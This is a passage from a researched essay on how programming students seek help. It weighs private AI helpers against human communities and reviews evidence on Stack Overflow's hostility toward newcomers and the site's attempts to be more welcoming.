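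An AI's answers don't have to be private, however. CS50 also put the Duck on the course's discussion forum, where everyone could see its replies to students' questions and staff could endorse, correct or delete them. Other students could then benefit from the exchange, but a shy student who asked there again had an audience, so this arrangement gives up the privacy that supporters value most.

### Friends, mentors and a letter of recommendation

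The critics' social argument is that help from a person often leads to something the asker didn't request. The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* quotes Jean Rhodes, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, on a student who wants to know how to change her major. A chatbot might send her to the registrar's office, while an adviser might ask why she wants to change and learn about her goals and what is going wrong.

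Over several years, such conversations build a network. Some of these people become friends or mentors. Others become what sociologists call weak ties, distant acquaintances who may one day pass on news of a job. Julia Freeland-Fisher, who studies education technology at the Clayton Christensen Institute, warned that students who take their questions to chatbots end up with "fewer and fewer people in their corner". A returning community college student said a chatbot "isn't going to give you a letter of recommendation."

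Computing students have particular reasons to talk to one another. Older students pass on what educators call the hidden curriculum, the unwritten rules and strategies not taught in class. A fourth-year student on the board of a computer science honour society told Hou and colleagues that beginners and experienced students now interacted much less. Talking to classmates can also give students a sense of belonging, the feeling that they fit in and are accepted and valued, which researchers have repeatedly linked to staying on the course.

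The beginner can't easily see any of this when she decides whom to ask, because she is comparing a quick answer with an awkward conversation, and the letter of recommendation is three years away. But the argument assumes that the conversation would have happened and gone well, and many questions lead to no relationship. A senior engineer at Anthropic found it sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but added that they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster."

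### What 17 students told Hou and colleagues

Hou and colleagues give the most detailed account of these losses. They interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Eight of the students used generative AI daily, seven used it occasionally, and two did not use it at all.

Thirteen of the 17 students said that asking classmates for help now often involved AI, including a woman who had never used it herself. When she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they gave her code that she assumed came from ChatGPT. Another student said that when a friend asks her a question, she puts it to ChatGPT, passes on the answer and gets warm thanks, although, in her words, "I did nothing". A first-year student said that people who admit they are struggling now hear, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead."

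This last example is awkward for both sides. The struggling student had overcome her fear and asked a person, as the critics want, but that person referred her to an AI. Hou and colleagues suspect that students who get this reply will be less willing to ask people again. If so, having a private helper available makes it harder to ask in public, even for those who would have preferred to.

Students also missed working through assignments together. One valued the camaraderie of knowing that "you're both suffering in the assignment", and found help from friends more comforting than help from ChatGPT. He used ChatGPT anyway, because asking a friend no longer seemed worth the time and effort. Another was more motivated when it was "you and your friends grinding it out". Course channels on Discord, a group-chat service, had become less active. One student remembered a lot of people asking about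 labs and homework there, but in her new classes "nobody really talks". Another had browsed Discord and Slack to read other people's questions and stopped once she started using ChatGPT, a change that a count of posted questions would not show.

Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their learning community, such as more isolation. A daily user said that relying on ChatGPT might leave him "more isolated" in his room. One student said people had become less social and asked each other less, but when asked about his own habits, he said AI had affected him "only a little bit" and that he still compared solutions with friends.

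Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen and how they feel, but not how common they are, and Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal. The study relied on students' memories, with no counts of messages or study groups before and after ChatGPT, and three of the students were first-years with little university life to compare. The interviewers asked directly how AI might be affecting the students' community, which encourages people to blame AI for changes that the pandemic or a heavier timetable may have caused. Hou and colleagues also recruited partly through student organisations and Discord servers, where they were more likely to find people who would notice a community fading than people who had never joined one.

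Other evidence partly supports this account. Six of the 13 computer science instructors in Gu and colleagues' study had seen fewer students in office hours. One said students were more solitary and that in the past, "when you cheated, you have to make friends." *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) reports that in a second programming course, 433 students wrote 834 forum posts in spring 2023, and 442 students wrote 334 in autumn 2025. But the steep fall came only in autumn 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, and there was no comparison group. Office-hour visits then rose from about 2.4 to 3.1 per student when the course first permitted AI, though it also introduced assessment retakes at the same time.

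The isolation is harder to find in a much larger study. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 138,386 students to compare courses that relied heavily on take-home work with courses that didn't, before and after ChatGPT. Students' ratings of their own interest and understanding showed no robust fall in the courses where AI was most useful. However, course evaluations don't measure friendships, and the comparison would not have detected a rise in loneliness that was equal across all courses.

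### Who was in those communities

Supporters reply persuasively that the lost communities never included everyone. The students who miss the busy Discord are the ones who used to talk there. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) reports that students in one programming course requested help with only 831 of their 120,583 submissions in 2022, or 0.7%. Students probably didn't need help with most of the rest, since they often submit code just to check it. But an earlier study of a similar system found that only a third of the students who opened the help request form went on to write a request.

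Some people also had good reason to keep away. One instructor told Kanchi and colleagues that his welcoming words had little effect on a student who had met "six TAs who implicitly told me I don't belong here". Another said that teaching assistants could be "jerks" after years of students demanding answers. Kanchi and colleagues cite research in which some groups, including minoritised women, found remote courses safer and more inclusive, although remote learning is often blamed for weakening students' sense of belonging. Advice to build relationships is of limited use to someone whose previous attempts left them feeling unwelcome.

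Rhodes has heard many reasons for not asking, including "I don't want people to realize I don't fit in here." She concludes that colleges should help students overcome this reluctance, and she co-founded a course that tries to do so. According to The Markup, students who take it are three times more likely to graduate, although those who sign up may already be more determined. A supporter of AI helpers could accept all of this and still want students to be able to get an answer right away.

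The critics' strongest reply is that getting answers from an AI doesn't make anyone part of the community. An outsider can finish the assignment with a chatbot and still have no mentor. Students who can't ask their families how university works have the most to lose when older students stop explaining it. If confident students leave the forum because they no longer need it, anyone who works up the courage to post will find fewer people to reply.

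Whether AI takes people away from one another depends on what it replaces. Computing students usually go online before they ask a person, according to research reviewed in *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, so many questions to an AI may replace a web search. That study found that AI had not displaced the older sources of help, as Mahmoud (2026) notes in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, but the study appeared before Hou and colleagues' interviews.

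### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could check:

- How many beginners kept quiet because they feared judgement? If most had other reasons, such as wanting to solve the problem alone, removing the audience will free fewer people than supporters expect.
- Do the people who avoided asking humans now ask an AI, or do those who already asked plenty of questions simply ask more?
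- When someone takes a question to an AI, would she otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web or given up? The social argument applies mainly to the first case.
- Do beginners who get help from an AI later solve problems unaided as well as those who had to work their question out for another person?
- Did AI empty the public forums and course channels, or were they already declining, and what have their silent readers lost?
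- Do people who rely on AI for help end up with fewer friends and mentors, and is that also true of those who had few to begin with?

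## How hostile the forums were

After Hanlon's essay, Stack Overflow tried to measure how hostile its comments were. The company's *Welcome Wagon* (2018) describes a small program that employees used to mark each comment under a post as fine, unwelcoming or abusive. "Unwelcoming" meant condescending, snarky or sarcastic in a way that wasn't abusive but might make someone hesitate to take part. Fifty-seven employees, from developers to executives, made 13,742 ratings of 3,992 comments.

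By majority vote, raters judged 92.3% of the comments fine, 7.4% unwelcoming and 0.3% abusive. Ties counted as the worse rating, which will have raised the last two figures slightly. The company's typical examples, pieced together from real comments, included "This error is self explanatory" and "Please post the real code if you hope to get any help." A busy expert might see both as advice, but the student with the `input()` error would learn from the first only that she should have understood it.

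### Raters who could not agree

The median employee found 6.5% of comments unwelcoming, but four employees found none and three found more than one in five. Stack Overflow measured the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Employees' alpha was 0.39 on comments that at least three of them had rated, while social scientists look for about 0.8. To illustrate, suppose there are only two labels and every rater calls 7% of comments unwelcoming. Two raters who chose those comments at random would still agree 87% of the time, because each would call nearly everything fine. With an alpha of 0.39, they would agree about 92% of the time, but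 when one called a comment unwelcoming, the other would do the same only about 43% of the time.

That autumn the company opened the task to moderators, to people who had responded to Hanlon's essay by offering to help make the site kinder, and to a sample of registered users. Stack Overflow reports that 525 of them spent at least 15 minutes on it and made 253,807 ratings of 40,358 comments. The median participant rated 3.5% of comments as unwelcoming, about half the employees' figure. Employees marked the most comments as unwelcoming, followed by moderators, ordinary registered users, and then the people who had offered to help.

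This would be surprising if the complaints came from oversensitive outsiders. The difference remained when the company compared groups that had rated the same comments. The company thought that people who know the site well become more alert to its problems. Someone who has watched many conversations end with "Please learn how to use a debugger" may read the comment as a dismissal, while an outsider may take it as a tip. Jon Ericson, a Stack Exchange employee, suspected that years of complaints had primed him and his colleagues to notice rudeness. Both explanations could be true. A spot check suggested that the volunteers had marked only the clearest cases. Raters with high reputations on the site saw about as much unfriendliness as raters with low ones.

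However, no rater was reading comments on her own question, and people the site had already driven away were unlikely to spend an hour rating its comments. Raters who know the site also seem to agree with one another more. Stack Overflow (2012) had earlier collected 20 ratings for each of 7,000 comments through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The ratings were generally positive, and comments seemed to be getting friendlier. But the company later noted that its Mechanical Turk raters had agreed with one another much less than its employees did.

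### One to three a month

Stack Overflow also estimated how often an ordinary visitor would see an unwelcoming comment. It assumed that a developer visits once or twice a week and looks up a question that has an answer, with two comments on each. She would see four comments a visit, or about 17 to 35 a month. If 7% of comments are unwelcoming, she would see about one to two and a half unwelcoming comments a month. The company, which thought the true rate might be anywhere from 5% to 10%, estimated one to three.

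The measured share of rude comments depends heavily on who judges them. Users can flag a comment as rude, and it disappears if a moderator accepts the flag. In *The Unfriendly Robot*, Punyon and Montrose calculated that moderators had accepted such flags on only 0.105% of comments, about a thirty-third of the outside raters' figure. The two developers suspected that users were missing many rude comments, so they trained a program on previously flagged comments to propose flags to moderators. With its help, the share rose to 0.78%.

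| Who decided | Share of comments | What a typical visitor would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators, from users' flags | 0.105% | one every two to five years |
| Moderators, from users' and the program's flags | 0.78% | one every four to seven months |
| Median outside rater | 3.5% | about one a month |
| Median employee | 6.5% | one or two a month |
| Employees by majority vote | 7.4% | one to three a month |

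None of these figures is the true rate. People using the site are busy with their own problems and rarely flag a sneering comment, whereas the raters were looking for unfriendliness. Moderators also accepted some of the program's flags because the comments deserved removal for reasons other than unfriendliness.

Even a low rate of unwelcoming comments can put people off. If a first question draws three comments and 7% of comments are unwelcoming, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. At a rate of 3.5%, it is about 10%. This assumes that unwelcoming comments are randomly distributed. They are probably more common on weak questions, which would make the risk higher for a beginner and lower for a careful expert.

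Punyon and Montrose pointed out that the person an unfriendly comment addresses reads it once or twice, while dozens or hundreds of others read it over the years. Stack Overflow thought that one such comment a month would not drive everyone away, but would persuade a few more people each month not to contribute. If it persuaded one in a hundred would-be contributors each month, about 21 in every hundred would have given up after two years. Nobody has measured the monthly rate, and it could be far smaller than one in a hundred. When the company asked users what they found most frustrating or unappealing about the site, unfriendliness was the most common kind of answer, though only about 10% of respondents gave it.

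### Ninety-five per cent fine

Critics of the company's campaign, however, used the same ratings to question whether there was a problem that justified so much effort, since about 95% of comments were fine and almost none were abusive. The low agreement among raters supports their case, because removing every comment that someone finds unwelcoming would mean deleting many that most readers consider harmless.

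Ericson replied that the 95% settled nothing, since most people who used the site would have guessed between 90% and 99%. He thought it more useful to ask what level would make people leave, and wrote a computer simulation to explore it. Its three types of user come from the writer Shamus Young. Kind users always raise the tone, harsh users always lower it, and everyone else copies the tone around them. Kind users leave if they see too many unwelcoming comments. The simulated community looks stable for a long time, though a less tolerant member occasionally leaves. Once enough of them have gone, the tone worsens, more people leave as a result, and the community collapses quickly.

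Ericson guessed that people with high standards would leave when 20% of the comments they saw were snarky. He noted that this could happen to someone even if more than 90% of all comments were fine. By chance alone, a person who reads 20 comments a month will see four or more unwelcoming ones in about one month out of 21 if 7% of all comments are unwelcoming, but only about once in 18 years if 3.5% are. So on Ericson's assumptions, whether the site was in danger depends on a rate that the raters couldn't agree on.

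The collapse also follows from those assumptions, because the model gives only kind users a reason to leave. If harsh users sometimes got bored, or moderators suspended them, the community might recover. Ericson had written the model only the week before, admitted it was difficult to validate, and said he was no closer to knowing the right level. His best evidence came from several chat rooms on the network, where people who wanted civil conversation had given up and those who stayed believed coarse jokes were fine.

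### Rejection without a rude word

A newcomer can take a downvote, a closed question, a deletion or silence as a rejection, even if nobody is rude. Counting rude comments therefore misses the problem that Chipps described.

*An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* (Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues, 2022) compared newcomers' posts with everyone else's in 2020. Of the newcomers' 1.16 million posts, 9.35% had a negative score, against 3% for other users. The site's users closed 4.54% of newcomers' posts and 1.57% of the rest, and marked 3.31% as duplicates, against about 1.2%. Newcomers were more likely to be given a reason for a negative score, though. By the paper's counts, about 23% of their negatively scored posts had no comment or other sign of what was wrong, compared with about 32% for other users.

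Part of the large gaps in scores and closures probably comes from how Jobair and colleagues defined a newcomer. They counted anyone who had registered in the last 45 days or had 50 reputation points or fewer. Because they ran their queries in August 2021 on posts from 2020, nobody could qualify by registration date, and only a person's reputation in August 2021 mattered. A beginner whose first question earned five upvotes would have 51 points and count as a regular user, while someone who joined in 2012 and never earned a point would count as a newcomer. A group chosen for low reputation will naturally include many people whose posts did badly.

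Jobair and colleagues also manually checked 968 posts by 300 newcomers and concluded that about 49% had run into difficulties. They got this figure by adding together the posts with negative scores, the duplicates, the closed posts and the posts with no response, so a closed duplicate with a negative score could count three times.

About 18% of newcomers' posts got no response of any kind, compared with nearly 21% of other users' posts. Jobair and colleagues were alarmed that 53.81% of the newcomers who got no response never posted again, but they gave no comparison group. Their totals allow a rough comparison. In 2020, 619,171 newcomers wrote 1,161,701 posts. Each newcomer had one last post that year, so 53.3% of all newcomers' posts were the writer's last of the year, whatever response they got. On these figures, newcomers stopped posting about as often whether or not they got a response.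 Silence may matter more after a first question, as Ahmed and colleagues' results suggested.

Deletion is the hardest of these to study, but a badge called Peer Pressure records some of it. Users earn the badge when they delete one of their own posts with a score of −3 or lower. Jobair and colleagues counted 153,515 newcomers who held it.

### Why so many post only once

About half of Stack Overflow's users contribute only once, according to *One-Day Flies on StackOverflow* (Slag, de Waard and Bacchelli, 2015). Slag and colleagues called them "one-day flies" and tested several explanations for why they stopped. According to Jobair and colleagues' summary, new users did not post more duplicates, choose rarer topics or get fewer views, but their questions more often got no response, and other people removed their posts more often.

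A correlation between getting a poor reception and not returning could appear even if the reception had no effect. A student who posts a hurried question the night before a deadline may get a poor reception and have no interest in returning anyway. Another may get a perfect answer, finish the course and never need the site again. To find out whether poor receptions drive people away, researchers would have to compare similar people with similar questions who happened to get different receptions.

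Some later studies are also hard to interpret because people who post more collect more answers and reputation. Mahbub, Manjur and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Factors Influencing User Contribution and Predicting Involvement of Users*, grouped people who joined in 2017 by how many questions they had asked. One-time askers had received 1.10 answers on average, and those with more than five questions had received 15.70. These look like totals per person, so they would rise with the number of questions even if every question got the same treatment. The same paper describes a program that predicts with 88.69% accuracy who will post again, but a person with fifteen answers has almost certainly posted more than once already. Jobair and colleagues (2023), in *The Ugly Side of Stack Overflow*, report that regular users were 6.71 times as active as newcomers who had met with difficulties, and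 infer that the difficulties made newcomers less active. But the study defined newcomers by their low reputation, and users earn reputation by being active.

Ericson (2018) tried to predict how many more questions users would ask after their first. He used the answers, comments, votes and edits the first question received, the sentiment of the response, and whether anyone closed or deleted the question. Together, these factors explained just under 2% of the variation in how many more questions users asked. Ericson still thought the model was useful for showing which reactions mattered and in which direction. The low figure doesn't rule out a strong effect on some people, since a few users ask dozens of questions for reasons that no record of their first one would reveal. But it suggests that later activity depended mostly on other things.

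A better comparison follows the same person across communities. *All Who Wander* (2015), a study of people who post in many online communities, reports that their first posts got better feedback in the communities they returned to than in those where they posted only once. This difference can't come from some people writing bad posts everywhere, but people may have written worse first posts in the communities that interested them less.

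On other sites, however, criticism can make people post more. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied comments on four news sites and found that people whose comments got bad ratings wrote more comments afterwards, and worse ones. Those who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. PsyPost's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* describes a study that compared equal falls in users' scores. A fall from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100, and users who had the more noticeable fall were more likely to post again.

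A beginner seeking help with a broken program may react to a downvote differently from someone trying to win an argument about the news, though. *Stack Overflow Users Responses to Toxicity* (Sokiyna, Herfurth and Sharma, 2024), an exploratory study, found defensive replies and self-criticism as well as avoidance. With such varied reactions, the average effect on participation could be close to zero even if many users had left the site.

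All of these studies also start with people who posted. Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta (2022), in *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies*, found that 66% of the site's 16.3 million accounts had never asked or answered anything. They took this as a sign that most people find what they need in older answers. Some surely do, but people who were afraid to post would leave the same blank record, so researchers would have to ask users why they never posted.

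### What women said stopped them

For *Paradise Unplugged* (2016), Ford, Smith and colleagues interviewed 22 women who programmed, ranging from students who had never posted on Stack Overflow to one of its 100 highest-ranked users. They identified 14 barriers to taking part, each described by at least two of the women. They then asked 134 women and 1,336 men how much each barrier kept them from contributing.

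The table lists all 14 barriers. Its third column is a rough judgement of whether each barrier concerns how other users might react. The last column shows which barriers women rated significantly higher than men did in the study's statistical test.

| Barrier | Interviewees (of 22) | Other users' reactions? | Higher for women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting code down to something strangers can follow | 20 | No | No |
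| Fear of harsh criticism | 18 | Yes | No |
| Lack of time | 17 | No | No |
| Doubt that one knows enough to help | 13 | Partly | Yes |
| Not knowing the site's features | 11 | No | Yes |
| Only hard questions left to answer | 10 | No | No |
| Fear of adding a duplicate or unimportant question | 9 | Partly | No |
| Discomfort with strangers | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Intimidating size of the community | 9 | Yes | Yes |
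| Learning the unwritten etiquette | 9 | Partly | No |
| Having to prove one has searched | 9 | Partly | No |
| No guarantee of a good answer | 7 | No | No |
| Friends are easier to ask | 6 | No | No |
| Looking idle at work | 4 | No | Yes |

Fear was common. One woman said it was hard enough to ask for help without getting "rude help", and another said the tone made her feel she was "walking into a boy's club". But most interviewees described a practical barrier that friendlier comments would not have removed. Turning their problem into something a stranger could answer took too much work, because their programs depended on too many other pieces or contained code that belonged to their employer.

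Women's average rating for fear of criticism in the survey was 0.4 points higher than men's on a five-point scale, about the same as the gap for discomfort with strangers. Ford and colleagues made 42 comparisons, so they accepted a difference only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.0012. Discomfort with strangers passed this test, but fear of criticism, with a p-value of 0.004, did not. This doesn't show that men and women feared criticism equally. Fear of criticism was also the barrier that the largest share of women agreed with. Men were more divided. Their most common answer was "strongly agree", but their median was neutral.

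Ford and colleagues also compared people with and without a Stack Overflow account. Those without one were more troubled by seven barriers, including discomfort with strangers, the size of the community and the fear of adding clutter. Fear of harsh criticism was not among the seven. It evidently troubled many people who had joined too, so it can't by itself explain why others stayed out.

These are reasons for not contributing, whether by asking or answering. Doubting one's expertise, or finding only hard questions left, mainly stops people from answering. That reluctance was widespread even among people who had posted before. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) reports that only about half of the users who had joined since 2014 and posted at least five times had posted an answer within two years. Ford and colleagues also found most of their 22 interviewees through a mailing list for women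 in computing and among their own acquaintances, and nearly half worked in industry. Beginners might have ranked the barriers differently.

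## What happened when forums tried to be kinder

If an unfriendly reception drives newcomers away, a forum that treats them better should keep more of them. Stack Overflow has tried several times to do this since Hanlon's essay, and the results of some attempts have been compared with what would probably have happened without them. The earliest attempts asked regulars to be patient, while later ones mostly tried to improve questions before regulars saw them.

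### A label beside the name

On 22 August 2018, Stack Exchange began putting a "new contributor" label beside newcomers' names to remind other users to treat them considerately. The label appeared on everything a newcomer posted in the week after their first question or answer. *Can Badges Foster a More Welcoming Culture on Q&A Boards?* (Santos, Burghardt and colleagues, 2020) tested whether first questions drew fewer negative comments after the change, and whether more newcomers returned, defined as posting again between three days and three months after their first question.

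A simple comparison of July with September would mislead, because newcomers' behaviour also changes with the season. Santos and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-difference design, which subtracts the change around the same date in 2017, when there was no label:

effect = (after − before, in 2018) − (after − before, in 2017)

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of newcomers returned before the date in 2018 and 19% after it, compared with 22% and 21% in 2017. The return rate fell by one percentage point in 2018, but it fell by the same amount in 2017 without the label, so the label's estimated effect is zero. This estimate is valid only if, without the label, the rate would have changed by the same amount in 2018 as in 2017.

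In the first month, the share of first questions with at least one negative comment fell by 1.13%, and there was no such fall in 2017. The improvement came from questions with one to four comments. Comments on questions with five to ten, which are closer to the pile-ons that Chipps described, got no kinder. Retention fell by 0.91%, but it had fallen by a similar amount in 2017. Over the longer window, which ran to five months after the launch, Santos and colleagues found no significant effect on retention, and the effect on comments had almost disappeared. They suspected that regulars had got used to the label. On five of 34 smaller sites, negative comments fell by 5% to 11% at first, but that didn't last either.

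Santos and colleagues looked for negative comments using VADER, a program that scores a text mainly by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative ones. VADER would probably score "Please post the real code if you hope to get any help" as positive because of "please", "hope" and "help", although the company gave it as an example of an unwelcoming comment. It would probably score "The error comes from a bad index" as negative, though it only describes a bug. The real change in manners may therefore have been larger or smaller than 1%. VADER also can't detect downvotes or closures.

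The result is weak evidence about whether hostility drives people away, because if the label barely changed how regulars behaved, it was unlikely to change how many newcomers stayed.

### A falling sense of belonging

The label was one of many changes in those years, which also included a new code of conduct and the program that searched for unfriendly comments. Meanwhile, the company's annual developer survey asked people whether they felt part of the Stack Overflow community. Ericson (2020), in *Does the 2020 survey show Stack Overflow made progress on its welcoming initiative?*, compiled the share who felt at least somewhat part of it:

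| Year | Men | Women | Non-binary, genderqueer or gender non-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.9% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| 2019 | 50.0% | 33.8% | 31.1% |
| 2020 | 44.5% | 30.0% | 27.1% |

Each group's figure fell by 12 to 14 points. Some of the fall reflects a change in who answered. The company had begun advertising the survey more widely, and the share of respondents who had never asked or answered a question rose from 17.3% to 22.3%. But even if none of those people felt they belonged, the increase in their share would explain only about 3.5 points of the men's fall. The wider advertising may also have reached more people who had posted once and felt no attachment, but the figures don't show how many. The gap between men and women rose only slightly, from 13.6 points to 14.5.

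The company also fell out with many of its most active users in 2019, and respondents who felt less welcome often mentioned those events. Ericson, who had been involved in them, admitted he was biased. He thought the campaign might have helped some people while the company's mistakes alienated others, so the average would still fall.

He also came to doubt that feeling welcome matters much compared with needing help. He wrote that posts from India had consistently received lower average scores than posts from comparable Western cities, yet Indian developers' share of the site had hardly changed since 2015. He suggested that a programmer there might have no other way to solve a problem, whereas he could ask a colleague. If he was right, some of the people a forum treats worst will keep coming back, and retention figures will not reflect the harm to them.

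### A mentor before the audience

Denae Ford, who led the study of the barriers women faced, ran a more ambitious 33-day trial with Stack Overflow's staff on the live site. The results first appeared in 2018, and Ford (2019) describes the trial in *Identity-Based Signals and E-Mentorship to Support Engagement in Online Programming Communities*. When a novice pressed the button to post a question, the site sometimes offered her a chat with a mentor first. If she accepted, her draft opened in a chat room, where an experienced volunteer suggested improvements but was not there to answer the question. Only the novice could edit the draft.

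The mentors taught the site's norms without relaxing them. They suggested clearer titles, showed novices how to format code, and asked for the shortest program that reproduced the problem. One advised a novice to delete "Thank you!" because, although it seemed polite, "people object to it on Stack Overflow." Another novice, after getting help, wrote, "I hope this time people won't attack me."

Among mentored questions, 25% received a positive score and 25% a negative one. Among questions from eligible novices who had no mentor, 18% were positive and 30% negative. Mentored questions scored about 50% higher on average, but the absolute difference was small because about half of all the questions scored exactly zero, which kept the average low.

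The site offered mentoring to 71,068 novices, but only 520 entered a room, and 271 of those talked to a mentor and went on to post. People who accept coaching and see it through are probably more careful than those who don't, and might have written better questions anyway. Ford acknowledged this, but she had looked at the drafts as they arrived and found the faults that usually leave questions unanswered. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would have avoided the problem, but so few people accepted that even a large benefit would not have shown up in the results.

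More than 99% of these novices turned down, or overlooked, free help from a person. Many probably wanted an answer rather than a lesson in how to ask. Other mentors could also watch the rooms, and their pictures appeared at the side of the screen, which Ford thought might have made novices more reserved. The 26 participants who answered a survey mostly found the help useful and felt more comfortable posting afterwards. Some had wanted to be sure their mentor was human, and one asked, "are you real?..or robot?"

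The results cover scores and satisfaction, so they don't show whether mentored novices came back. Ericson regretted that the company abandoned the project, though he accepted that it would have been hard to run on a larger scale.

### Forms that ask first

A form can give some of the same advice without volunteers. In March 2019 the company launched a guided question form, much like the one Hanlon had planned. Stack Overflow's *Research Update* (2019) reports a randomised test, run before the launch on askers with fewer than 111 reputation points. Bad questions fell by 5.12% and good ones rose by 1.12%.

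After the launch, the company compared first questions written with and without the form, adjusting for factors such as reputation and account age. Questions written with the form were 20% less likely to be bad and attracted over 20% fewer unfriendly comments, as counted by the company's detection program. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because users could choose whether to use the form. About 15% of those with low reputations opted out, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the company didn't measure.

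The same analysis bears on the older argument about whether bad questions cause the hostility. Good first questions drew over 70% fewer unfriendly comments than bad ones, as the regulars would have predicted. But for questions of similar quality, people with 11 points or fewer received about 40% more unfriendly comments, and people with accounts less than a day old received about 20% more. So newcomers seem to have been treated worse than the quality of their questions explains. But "good" and "bad" are crude categories, and the company's usual measure of quality, as Ford describes it, depends on votes, so a reader annoyed by a question could both downvote it and write the unfriendly comment.

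That autumn the company replaced the guided form with a single form for everyone. It showed new users a greeting and a description of what to expect, and later gathered all its warnings on one review screen. Stack Overflow's *Research Update* of November 2019 reported that, in a randomised test, 3% more of the people who clicked "Ask Question" went on to post. The share of good questions dipped at first and recovered once the company added the review screen. The effect on posting is small, but it concerns people who would otherwise have given up before they posted, and most of the other tests leave them out.

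### Staging Ground

Staging Ground, which Stack Overflow tried out in 2022 and launched in June 2024, resembles Ford's mentoring without the live chat. A first-time asker's question goes to a private area, where users with at least 500 reputation points review it. They can approve the question, request minor or major changes, or mark it as off-topic or a duplicate, according to the company's *Introducing Staging Ground*. The asker revises and resubmits it, and the site publishes it when it is ready. First-time askers enter automatically, so the scheme doesn't depend on their accepting an offer.

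During the trial, 50 volunteers reviewed more than 8,000 questions, and Stack Overflow (2024) reported that the rate of successful questions nearly doubled. Stack Overflow's *Community Products Roadmap Update, January 2025* (2025) put the rise at 35% to 71%. No other reform on the site comes close to this, but how much the reviewers helped depends on whether the company counted all submitted drafts or only published questions. Suppose 100 beginners submit drafts, of which 35 would have succeeded without help. If reviewers publish those 35 and 15 others and turn back the rest, 70% of the published questions succeed, although no question has improved. If instead 71 of the 100 succeed, the reviewers have helped 36 people. The roadmap gives only the percentages. Some of the gain is probably real, since reviewers do get askers to add missing code and error messages, but some of it may come from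 turning back weak drafts.

The reviewers also got tired, and one wrote on Stack Overflow's discussion board that the volunteers in the trial "got burnt out". Questions then sat unseen for 24 hours before the site published them automatically, so a beginner could wait a day and get no advice. The company admitted that these reviews took much longer than other volunteer work and that sending every new question through them might overwhelm the reviewers. Raymond and Moen had defended strictness on the grounds that experts' time is scarce, and private help takes more of that time per question than closing the question does.

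The same reviewer noticed that askers fairly often said partway through a review that they had solved the problem themselves. Ford's mentors saw this too. It fits the rubber-duck argument, but it left reviewers unsure what to do with a question whose writer no longer needed an answer.

### Software that reads the draft

Staging Ground's reviewers kept writing the same comments, so Stack Overflow tried having software make them first. According to the company's *A look under the hood* (2025), a language model alone was unreliable. Its feedback was repetitive, it mentioned the programming language's version under every heading, and its rating didn't change after the asker revised the draft. The engineers therefore trained separate models to check each draft for a clear problem, what the asker had tried, details of the error, and a short example that reproduces it. Google's Gemini then turned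 the results into suggestions, which the asker could ignore.

Stack Overflow (2025) tested this Question Assistant in two experiments, hoping that reviewers would approve more questions and finish sooner. Neither approval rates nor review times improved significantly. The company still called the experiments a success, because slightly more questions stayed open and, among those, 12% more received either an answer or a score of at least two. This result is more likely to be due to chance because the company tracked several measures and the one that improved was not its original target. The roadmap also said the 12% meant questions were more likely to get an answer, although a question with a score of two and no answer would count. On 6 March 2025 the company extended the assistant to everyone using the guided form.

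For the student with the `input()` error, the assistant might have pointed out that she hadn't included the error message. But by 2025, a language model that could help her write the question could also have told her to use `int(input())`.

### Questions with no single answer

In late October 2025, Stack Overflow began a trial that let participants ask for advice and opinions. Others could no longer close these questions for being opinion-based. Stack Overflow also removed reputation points and accepted answers from these questions, and replaced the voting arrows with thumbs.

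About two months later, Stack Overflow's staff reported more than 1,600 such questions, which drew about three times as many replies as ordinary ones. Users flagged 2.9% of the new posts as problems, compared with 3.26% of ordinary ones. Most of the questions asked for explanations, such as why a framework behaves as it does. Regulars responded that posts naturally get more replies if nobody can close them and the format encourages chat.

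Questions of the new type came mainly from established users. Their median reputation was 113 points and their median account age was about seven years, compared with 11 points and two and a half years for people asking ordinary troubleshooting questions. Some regulars suspected that experienced users had picked the new type by mistake because the options were confusing. Either way, the trial gave more freedom to people who already knew the site, so it provides little evidence about beginners.

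According to the same staff post, users closed nearly 40 to 50% of incoming questions each month, after seven years of efforts to make the site more welcoming. Staff suggested sending every question to a "Workshop", where helping the asker would come first, and letting experts promote the best material to an "Archive". PHP Delusions had proposed a similar system. One regular raised the objection Atwood would have expected, writing "I'm not in it to help an individual", and threatened to leave. Another concluded that "Nothing worked" after listing the detection program, the label, the guided form and Staging Ground.

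### A place for beginners on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has better evidence on whether kinder treatment keeps newcomers, because researchers there have run randomised trials that measured retention. Its Teahouse is a question page for new editors, where answerers follow agreed norms. In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) invited some new editors and not others, and the invited ones were more likely to keep editing. The Teahouse is public, so privacy can't explain the result. Its answerers have chosen to spend time with beginners, whereas many of Stack Overflow's regulars were hoping for harder questions.

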